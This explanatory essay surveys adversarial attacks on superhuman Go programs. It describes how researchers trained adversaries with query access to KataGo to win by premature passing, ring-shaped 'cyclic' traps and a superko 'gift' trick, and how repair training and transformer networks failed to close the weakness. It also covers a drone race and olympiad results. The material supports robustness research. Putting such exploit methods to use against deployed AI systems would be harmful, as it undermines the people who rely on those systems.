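Conditions were much closer to equal in the drone race that a team from Delft University of Technology won in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, the team's own account, explains that the organisers designed the drone for both the AI teams and the human pilots. The AI had a single forward-facing camera, which gave it a view similar to the human pilots' view. Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship* reports that the team first beat 13 other AI teams and then won a knockout tournament against the human finalists, with a top speed of 95.8 km/h. Its opponents included three former champions of the Drone Champions League. Because the AI and the pilots had the same aircraft and a similar view, better hardware probably doesn't explain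 the win. But the tournament had few races, all on a single track, so it is weak evidence that the AI would reliably beat the same pilots.

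## How weak players beat the strongest Go programs

A program that beats a champion may still lose to people who have looked for its weaknesses, so the win alone doesn't show that it can beat every human. Few contests have tested this. Lee Sedol had five games against AlphaGo and no copy to practise on, DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity from its opponents on the ladder, and the public had four days to play OpenAI Five. Wang and colleagues tested it directly by training a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Their program usually beats KataGo, although it otherwise plays like a novice, and people have since learned to win the same way.

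### Liberties and eyes

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 board. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) treats the number of liberties as a local sign of how vulnerable a group is, and adds that the group's safety also depends on its eyes and the surrounding position.

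An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. If White surrounds a black group that has one eye and no other liberties, White can play inside the eye and capture the group. If the group has two separate eyes, White can't capture it, because a white stone played in either eye would have no liberties and Black would still have the other eye. Players call such a group alive. A surrounded group without two eyes can still survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it. If it can do neither, it is dead, even if the opponent hasn't captured it yet.

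A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. People then agree which stones are dead, remove them and count. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, which let a computer do the counting. Each side scores its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its stones surround, and White gets 6.5 points for moving second. The computer removes a player's stranded stones only from areas the opponent could keep even by passing on every turn. Players have to capture any other dead stones to get credit for them.

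### Training an opponent for one program

During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Before the game, Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position and read its output, but they did not use its weights. KataGo did not change while the adversary trained. Anyone with a copy of a Go program has this much access.

KataGo learned from both sides of games against itself. The adversary played KataGo and learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It started from random weights, which made it more likely to find odd strategies than to become a slightly better version of KataGo. Its network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about 1/48 as much arithmetic for each position.

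The main change was to how the search predicted the opponent's replies. In self-play, a program can predict them with its own network because the opponent is the same program. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network wherever KataGo was to move, sampling a reply from the probabilities it returned. On its own turns, the adversary searched much as AlphaGo did, using its own policy and value. It could therefore choose a move that would be terrible against a good player if KataGo was likely to answer it badly.

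This method predicts the move KataGo would choose without searching. Wang and colleagues also wrote a version that runs KataGo's search inside the adversary's, but it needs far more computation. If the adversary examines 600 positions and gives the simulated KataGo 100 visits each time, one move takes about 60,000 extra evaluations. They used the first method for training and for most of their tests.

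A random network loses every game against a strong opponent, which makes it hard to learn how to win. KataGo's developers have published the networks they saved throughout its training, so Wang and colleagues trained the adversary first against an early, weak one and moved on to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary beat the final network, they let KataGo search and raised its visits in stages from 2 to 131,072. The adversary had to win 75% of its games at each stage before moving on. It could also learn from games it lost, because networks of KataGo's type learn to predict who will own each point of the board as well as who will win.

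### Winning by passing

The first adversary trained against KataGo without search and won 1,047 of 1,048 games by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary secures one corner and leaves weak stones scattered over areas KataGo controls. KataGo passes, as if those areas already counted as its own, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The scattered stones are still on the board, so the empty points around them don't count for KataGo, and the adversary wins with its corner.

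Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, and KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move, KataGo's network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 134 points on average, when KataGo was actually one move away from losing by about 86.

Under human rules KataGo would have won, because the players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead. Some people therefore suspected that KataGo was following human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its settings for play with people, and that it had trained on this version of the computer rules at least as much as on any other. KataGo did lose under the rules it was set to play by, but the trick depends on how those rules count the score. The adversary could no longer win when KataGo searched only 32 visits per move, and KataGo needs about 128 before Wang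 and colleagues consider it superhuman, so the trick is poor evidence about KataGo at full strength.

Researchers blocked the passing attack with a rule that forbids KataGo from passing until the only moves left are inside its own secure territory. The patched program beat the passing adversary every time and was about as strong as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits. But the patch created a new weakness in seki, a standoff between two groups in which whoever plays first loses their stones, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, and it beat the patched program but not the original.

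### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, the adversary found an attack that doesn't depend on passing. It gets KataGo to build a large group that loops around and connects to itself, like a ring, and then captures the whole ring. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the paper's authors, analysed a typical game, in which the adversary had White and KataGo had Black with 1,600 visits per move:

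1. White opened with poor moves. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also have preferred Black.
2. At move 20 White began to build a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edges and let Black dominate the centre.
3. From move 74 White gradually surrounded the black stones that enclosed the dead group. Over more than 100 moves, Black's stones there joined up into a ring, with white stones inside and outside it.
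4. Until move 189 Black could have saved the ring with one simple move and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found it. Black didn't play it, and White's move 189 closed the trap.
5. The game continued for another 109 moves, but Black could no longer recover.

White's early moves seem to lose ground, but they may still help White. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo ignores several of White's later moves in the centre because it is so strong there, which gives White time to complete the outer wall. The dead stones inside the ring matter because KataGo's stones form the ring around them.

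The adversary always used 600 visits. These are its results against KataGo without the patch, with 95% intervals calculated as for the chess and Go matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96% to 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% |

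The adversary won most of its games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched version at 4,096 visits. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own did not improve its results, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that its strategy doesn't rely on looking further ahead.

The games are rarely close. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website by the research organisation where several of the paper's authors worked, shows eight games against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it has almost nothing left if the ring escapes.

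Training this adversary took about 2,220 days of computing on one V100 graphics card, about 14% of the 15,900 or more that KataGo's own training took. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Even these fractions are a lot of computing for an individual, and the adversary also had KataGo's finished network to practise on. With that much computing, a better training method might simply have produced a stronger Go player. Wang and colleagues would not have called that an attack, so they also had to show that the adversary plays Go badly.

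The adversary developed the cyclic attack gradually during training. Its early traps were short and followed no pattern that Pelrine could describe. Later it lured KataGo into making large groups with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could have captured immediately. This worked against KataGo's strong networks but became less effective against the weakest one. That network, like human beginners, often makes unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, and these sometimes saved its group by accident. Attacking ring-shaped groups became the adversary's usual method about halfway through training. Near the end, it learned to close its traps more moves before the capture, and only then did it regularly beat KataGo when KataGo used search.

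### Why KataGo's estimate stays above 99%

In most of these games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99% almost until the end. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the adversary captured the ring, long after the position was lost.

Search can correct a wrong evaluation only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the consequences. If KataGo's search reaches the capture of the ring, the loss is clear. If it stops a few moves earlier, the network rates the ring as safe, and the search uses its visits on other moves. Wang and colleagues counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the capture. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 games that KataGo lost with little search, and 8.4 in 25 games that it lost with ten million visits. The adversary seems to have learned to set up captures that are further ahead than its opponent's search looks.

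More search does help. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an older version of the adversary, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo's first choice was correct in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, and eight with 500,000. But in five harder positions, from games that KataGo had lost to the finished adversary with a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

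David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested why the network misjudges rings. The network processes the board in layers, and each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, it has to pass information along the stones from layer to layer. In a ring, this information can keep going round instead of stopping at the ends, as it does in an ordinary group. Wu hypothesises that the network does not detect when it has returned to a point it has already counted, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the ring as very safe.

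Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. In one position, KataGo's stones formed a complete ring. In the other, the ring was broken, but the same groups were alive and the best move was the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In the 26th layer, two or three of the 256 channels (each a grid of numbers covering the board) differed between the two positions across the whole grid. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference, and neither did the 26th layer when the researchers changed a stone in a ring that was already broken.

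The same channels also differed between this network and a later one that KataGo's developers had trained on ring positions. The channels are therefore probably related to the error, but the researchers caution that they may only reflect a fault in earlier layers. The study also used only a few positions, and it locates the error roughly without confirming Wu's explanation.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, also blame the way the network combines neighbouring points. They trained two networks on a million human games. One used only layers of the usual kind, and the other also had transformer layers, which can compare any two points on the board directly. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' adversary, the second network judged rings better and had what Ju and colleagues call an attack probability of 24%, compared with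 70% for the first. However, *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a program built with transformers still loses to versions of the attack.

### An adversary that loses to beginners

By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits corresponds to a lead of about 620 rating points. Wang and colleagues estimate that even with 512 visits, KataGo is more than 600 points above the world's top player. If rating leads added up, the adversary would be at least 1,200 points stronger than any human, and the top player would win about one game in a thousand against it.

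Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary twice. FAR AI's *Human games* gives his margins as 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The researchers let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

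The results form a circle, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats champions, and champions would easily beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues had some reason not to expect this, because one theory says such circles are common among weak players in games such as Go but become rarer as skill increases. If so, a program that had improved through millions of games against itself should have few opponents that are weaker overall but can beat it.

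The adversary may have been at a disadvantage against people because its search still modeled its opponent's replies on KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much, since the adversary does poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

### A person learns the attack

Pelrine studied records of the adversary's games and then used the attack himself without a computer's help. The Financial Times describes him as one level below the top amateur ranking, which makes him a strong player but far weaker than the professionals these programs beat. He set up a small group, let the program form a ring around it, then surrounded the ring and made the capture certain before the program defended. He also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

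In a game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, his inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95, he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its ring, and it did. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

He played most of his games on KGS against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available there. It was a custom version of KataGo run by people with no connection to the researchers. FAR AI reports that he won 14 of 15 games and lost the other, despite capturing the ring, because the program had enough points elsewhere. The 95% interval for his win rate runs from 68% to almost 100%. Even a 68% win rate would be remarkable, because top professionals almost never beat such programs in even games. He also gave the same program three, five and nine stones and won each time. With nine stones, a professional would beat any opponent,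 human or machine, almost every time.

He won 14 of the 15 games, all against the one version on the server, but press reports made the result sound like a win over KataGo in general. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, for example, reported that he had defeated "the KataGo system". He also beat KataGo itself and Leela Zero, another open-source program, so the weakness was not specific to that version. Mezha.Media quotes him as saying that the attack is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

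Pelrine's wins rule out the claim that no human could beat KataGo, but they don't show that a champion playing normally would do any better against it than before. They also show that years of use are a weak test for flaws. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had played against it and used it to analyse their games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness. Rings rarely occur in normal games, so people who played normally had little chance of finding it.

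Programmers had known about other weaknesses and fixed them one by one. The best known involves the ladder, a chase in which one player threatens a group move after move across the board. A beginner can follow a ladder to the end, but networks often misjudge whether the group will escape, so KataGo has a separate routine to check. Programmers can make this kind of fix only once they know about the weakness. After the attack became public, KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that new versions of the attack still beat it.

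### Other programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search modeled every opponent as KataGo. Wang and colleagues also tested it against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which had also learned through self-play. An earlier network of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but an ordinary player of its rank would not be expected to win any games.

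The attack worked better when a person used it. Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, probably because he could adapt to its replies, whereas the adversary kept predicting KataGo's moves. Other people later used the attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt, owned by the Chinese company Tencent, is not open source, so an attack learned from one program's published network can also defeat a program whose network the attackers have never seen. Wu and other members of the computer Go community have confirmed the weakness in KataGo, and Wu has confirmed the passing trick.

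Timbers and colleagues (2022) independently reached a similar result in *Approximate Exploitability*. They argue that results from ordinary play don't show how badly a program can do in the worst case. They train an opponent against a fixed program and use its winnings as a lower limit on the program's exploitability, as Lisý and Bowling had done in poker with a hand-written strategy. Because the opponent learns its strategy, the method can work in other games, and they tested it on several.

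In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero. Their opponent won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. It is uncertain whether the copy was superhuman, since it never played against people. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with three players whose level is better known. Their estimates for the copy at 800 visits ranged from about 300th among human players to slightly above the best, depending on the comparison.

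## Attempts to repair the Go programs, and whether they still count as superhuman

In December 2022 David Wu began training KataGo to resist the cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures a large ring-shaped group. By mid-2024 he had twice trained out the known attacks, and each time researchers had found new ones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a 2024 paper by Tom Tseng and four colleagues, tests his repair and two others. Tseng and three of those colleagues had also worked on the original attack.

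For each repair, the researchers trained a new adversary against a frozen copy of the repaired program. As before, the adversary could see the network's output for any position but not its weights. Training usually started from an earlier adversary, which takes much less compute than starting from random weights.

### Training on ring positions

KataGo learns by playing games against itself, which normally begin with ordinary openings. Wu started 0.08% of these games from hand-written positions that already contained rings, so that the network would train on the outcomes of such fights. As online Go players found other versions of the trap, he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

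After this training, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 network, which had received a full year of the new training, and beat it in two ways.

One attack did not use a ring. Go's superko rule forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a spot where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to take one back. Superko forbids KataGo from doing so immediately, and the adversary uses the delay to bring a dead group back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues consider this network superhuman. It works less well when KataGo searches more. The mistake is odd because the network receives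 an input marking the moves that superko forbids, and the gift would gain nothing even without the rule.

The other attack, a new cyclic one, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, probably because the training had closed off the alternatives.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 days of computing on a V100 graphics card. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. KataGo's training between December and May had taken about 8,000 such days. They stopped while the adversary was still improving,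 because games against a deeply searching KataGo took too much computing.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on people supplying the positions. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate it by training attacker and defender in turn:

1. The defender starts as the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues first attacked. It trains on a mixture of 82% games against itself and 18% games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, until its win rate stops rising.
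2. The adversary then trains against the new defender, until it wins most games at a set number of visits or runs out of its computing budget.
3. Both continue from where they stopped, for nine rounds.

At 256 visits per move, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained on, but it rarely reached 100%. This is a poor result against an opponent that beginners can beat. Defenders kept what they had learned in earlier rounds because games from those rounds stayed in their training data, and the last defender beat every earlier adversary.

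The ninth adversary nevertheless won 59% of games against the last defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that, like a real attacker, had never played the intermediate defenders. Its training started from an early stage of the original attack, before rings appeared, but still produced a version of the cyclic attack. Using less than 5% of the defender's training compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did give some protection against an attack trained with little compute.

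The repair training also weakened ordinary play. The original network, which had no such training, beat the last defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. By the Elo formula, this is a loss of about 115 rating points.

The computing shares in this table include the cost of the older adversary from which each new one started.

| Repaired program | Attack | Program's visits | Attack wins | Attack's computing, as a share of the program's |
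|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round defender | cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round defender | cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

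### Replacing the network

The program in the last row of the table tests a transformer in place of a convolutional network. Wu had traced the weakness to the network's convolutional layers, which combine information only from neighbouring points, and in 2023 he wrote that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better at Go.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch through self-play, using a vision transformer, a design for images. Training took 563 V100 days, little more than 1% of KataGo's total by then. The program won two of three games against professionals, and FAR AI estimates that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to a cyclic adversary. Training that adversary took almost five times as much computing as training its target, but most of that went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting the adversary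 took less computing than training the transformer. Even without adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

This rules out convolutional layers as the sole cause. Transformers might still help, since the program was far weaker than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper one might not have the weakness. Ju and colleagues trained a network with both kinds of layer. It made fewer mistakes than the ordinary network on 24 games with rings, and judged 80% of ladders correctly, compared with 59%. But those 24 games were fixed in advance, so they didn't test the network against attacks designed for it. KataGo had also learned to handle every attack it was shown, and then lost to attacks designed for the retrained version.

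### Three definitions of robustness

A program is robust, loosely speaking, if it does well even in its worst case. Tseng and colleagues define robustness for Go in three ways, and a program can meet some of these definitions without meeting all of them.

*Human robustness* requires a program to avoid blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. The test supposes an all-knowing observer who can hand any of the program's decisions to such a person. The program fails if, at some moments, that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. The person doesn't have to be better overall, because the observer picks the moments. "Deliberately" excludes beginners who capture stones out of habit and so escape the trap by accident, a protection they would lose as they improved.

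All the repaired programs fail this test. An amateur could counter the cyclic attacks by capturing the weak group inside the ring in time, and the gift attack by connecting the two stones instead of giving them away. Tseng and colleagues think an amateur would get these decisions right virtually every time.

*Training-compute robustness* is the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins at least a given share of games while searching no more per move than its target. If the share is one half, the figure can't exceed the computing used to train the target, because a copy wins half its games against the original. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because nobody can try every training method. For the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, the figure for winning three games in four is at most 9% of the computing used to train KataGo.

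*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly extra search helps the program overcome an adversary, compared with how quickly it helps the program beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. KataGo's training site estimates that each doubling of speed is worth 150 to 250 rating points. Going from 4,096 visits to 65,536 takes four doublings, or 600 to 1,000 points, so an ordinary opponent that won 75% of games at the lower setting should win between 1% and 9% at the higher one. The adversary against the May 2024 network still won 56%. The site's estimate comes from games with fewer visits, and the gain is probably smaller at these depths, but it would have to be several times smaller to explain the difference.

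### Why the weakness survives

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional layers and concluded by elimination that self-play is the likely cause, but they did not test this. A program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to try strategies that those copies would never fall for or attempt. It can settle into a way of judging groups that works in every game it plays in training but fails badly on rings. A direct test would be to train a Go program against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar, and see whether cyclic attacks still beat it.

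Wu's account of the data fits this explanation. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 LessWrong post, he estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand. A method of counting liberties that fails on them would then be right more than 99.9% of the time, so training would do almost nothing to push the network toward a more complicated one. He reported a dramatic shift in the network's evaluations within two months of adding ring positions, which suggests that the lack of examples had been a large part of the problem.

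But adding examples does not seem to give the network the general idea. In an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu describes a rule of thumb for spotting a false eye, meaning one that the opponent can eventually force a player to fill. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule can fail when a group forms a ring, because the stones also connect the other way round, so a group with two eyes that look false can live. This surprises people too, but they usually understand it after a few examples.

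Fights between rings and the groups around them differ in the number of liberties, the size of the eyes and how many groups take part, so a network needs examples of many separate cases. Wu argues that the number of combinations grows too fast for anyone to cover them all. The experimental results are consistent with his argument, since the variants that beat the repaired programs look almost the same to people and are no harder to defend against.

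### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Tseng and colleagues' experiments used only networks from May 2024 or earlier, and KataGo has changed a great deal since. Its developers released the first of a larger series of networks that month, followed by stronger ones in March and April 2026. By spring 2026, KataGo had learned from over 93 million games in its public training run. That summer, it moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a company announcement, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It doesn't mention rings, and AI Sensei sells game analysis, so it has an interest in praising the upgrade.

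In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the weakness is "still unsolved" as a research problem. His remarks may predate the interview's publication, since the interviewer describes the original research as a year or two old. No one appears to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against the 2026 networks. These networks are stronger than the ones Tseng and colleagues attacked and were trained on more ring positions, but the May 2024 network had the same advantages over earlier networks and still lost.

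### The case against calling them superhuman

The LessWrong post argues that Go programs are probably not superhuman because strong human players can beat them. This argument holds only if a superhuman program is one that no person can reliably beat, people have reliably beaten these programs, and those wins count as the players' own.

The evidence for reliable human wins is good but dated. Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo from early in its retraining. According to Tseng and colleagues, a human expert later reproduced new attacks by hand against KataGo's December 2023 network and against the vision transformer. No similar record exists for the 2026 networks. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in July 2026, but his wins aren't comparable because he had a two-stone handicap and tried to win by building territory.

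It is harder to say whether the wins belong to the person who played them. One reader of the post objected that people had only carried out a strategy found by a program, which was trained with 7% to 14% as much computation as KataGo. The post's writer answered that chess players regularly study opponents with computers and still get credit for their wins. The reader replied that beating Magnus Carlsen after querying a simulation of him millions of times would be a borderline case.

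Whether a win counts as human seems to depend more on what the player has to do at the board than on how much computing the preparation took. Pelrine learned an idea and applied it in positions that differed each time. He would have shown little about Go if he had memorised one long game and repeated it against a program that always gave the same replies. The people who found new ring positions online also did more than repeat moves. These wins count as human wins just as a win with a prepared opening does.

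The remaining premise is about the meaning of "superhuman." By that definition, a program is not superhuman if a person can learn to exploit a weakness in it, even if it wins every other game. The argument therefore works only against claims that no human can beat the program.

### The case for keeping the word

People who still call KataGo superhuman point first to ordinary play. Players who try to win even games by playing good Go lose to it, and no attack has changed this. KataGo still meets the usual definition of "superhuman" as long as people play as they would against each other.

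The condition excludes a legal strategy that anyone can now learn. Before 2022 this hardly mattered, because no one knew the strategy. Today a professional playing for a large prize would have good reason to use it, and KataGo's chances would depend on how well its latest training covers rings. Although KataGo has become stronger, calling it superhuman without the condition is therefore less accurate now than it was in 2021.

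The computing needed to discover the attack also matters less than it first seems. The original adversary took 2,220 V100 days, which shows that the flaw was hard to find, but people who learned the method later didn't have to repeat that work. The amount of computing would still matter if KataGo's developers could change the program faster than attackers could find new weaknesses. So far attackers have had the advantage against a fixed network, though they have to search again after each repair. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences.

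People may also have weaknesses that nobody has searched for in this way. This is plausible, since champions do blunder, but nearly impossible to test. A researcher can't make a frozen copy of Shin Jin-seo, check its reply to any position and play it hundreds of thousands of times. The real Shin would notice after a few losses and change his play, whereas the copy of KataGo under attack could not learn. A fair comparison would let KataGo keep training between games, a defence that Tseng and colleagues suggest for future work.

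Human champions are not known to have a weakness this simple. Their rivals study their games for a living, with money and titles at stake, and the players who beat them are nearly always strong themselves. But this study is a much weaker search for flaws than the one run against KataGo, so it could have missed a trick that works on champions. Even if such a trick exists, it would only show that people are as fragile as the programs, and the programs would be no harder to beat.

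### Does strong play become transitive?

In 2020, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that many games are shaped like a spinning top, with height standing for skill and width for the number of strategies that beat one another in circles. In their theory, these circles are common at middling skill and rare at the highest levels, so play becomes more transitive as skill increases.

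Czarnecki and colleagues' claim holds at the very tip, because a perfect player can't lose a pair of games with sides swapped and so can't be part of a circle. It is unclear whether KataGo is near the tip. Its rating suggests that it is, but it forms a circle with the original adversary and novices. The claim could still be true of Go if height were measured by results against every possible strategy, which would place KataGo lower than its rating suggests. But then nobody could use the claim to conclude from a high rating that a program is hard to beat.

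KataGo's developers try to guard against circles when they rate their own networks. According to the training site, rating games involve a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". But all of those networks are versions of KataGo, with similar training and probably similar weaknesses. The ratings can reveal a circle among them, but not an outside opponent that beats them all.

### Which senses survive

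KataGo is still better than a typical expert, and reliably better than the best humans in ordinary play. Both claims remain true despite the attacks, provided the speaker states the number of visits and specifies that the opponents are not using an attack built for the program.

The claim that no human could win, however well prepared, is false for KataGo as it was up to the end of 2023. It is unproven for the 2026 networks, and there is little reason to believe it, because each repaired network that researchers attacked resisted the known attacks but failed against a newly trained one. No one seriously claimed that Go programs play perfectly, and the lost games show that KataGo did not, since it had positions in which one simple move would have won.

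Researchers calculated how much the best possible opponent would win against the poker program Cepheus, but nobody can do this for KataGo. Even if the next search for an attack on KataGo failed, a better search might succeed.

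## Mathematical olympiads

People found KataGo's weakness by playing it repeatedly and adapting to its moves, which isn't possible in a competition with set problems. Among such competitions, AI developers have paid most attention to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils that began in 1959. Each country sends up to six pupils, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. They sit two exams of four and a half hours on consecutive days, each with three problems, using only pen and paper. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. About half the contestants win a medal, and roughly one in twelve wins gold. The problems are new every year and stay secret until the exam, so a program tested soon afterwards without internet access can't have seen the solutions.

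### What the judges reward

The first problem of the 2024 olympiad asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A few trials suggest that the answer is the even integers, and it is easy to check that they work. If α = 2m, the sum is m·n(n+1), which is a multiple of n. The harder part is to prove that no other number works:

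1. Subtracting an even integer from α changes the sum by a multiple of n, so it is enough to study numbers above −1 and up to 1. In that range, the only even integer is 0.
2. If α = 1, the sum for n = 2 is 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd.
3. If α lies between 0 and 1, let k be the first whole number for which kα reaches 1. The earlier terms are all 0 and the k-th is 1, so the sum is 1. Since k is at least 2, the sum is not a multiple of k.
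4. If α lies between −1 and 0, let k be the first whole number for which kα drops below −1. The earlier k − 1 terms are all −1 and the k-th is −2, so the sum is −(k + 1). This is not a multiple of k either, because k is again at least 2.

A correct answer without a proof earns few, if any, of the seven points for an olympiad problem. Judges look for a complete proof and give partial credit for real progress towards one. This makes the olympiad a harder test for a language model than a contest that requires only a numerical answer. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions, found that the best publicly available models outperformed the top 1% of human participants on the competitions it covered, but scored below 40% on the 2025 olympiad, where they had to write proofs.

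### From silver to full marks

In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, that worked together. AlphaProof combines a language model with the learning algorithm of AlphaZero and writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, AlphaProof proposes answers and then searches for a proof or disproof of each. It trains on the proofs that pass the check. AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model, which suggests extra points and lines to draw, with a program that derives their consequences.

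Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved the problem above and the hardest one in the contest, which only five pupils solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arrangement. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. Two former gold medallists marked the answers by the olympiad's rules: Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics), and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems.

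A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had scored 35 points by reading the official problems and writing proofs in ordinary English. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that Google's model finished within the 4.5-hour limit and that the olympiad's own graders marked its answers. OpenAI described its system as an experimental general-purpose model that worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI and had to agree on every score, according to the announcement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

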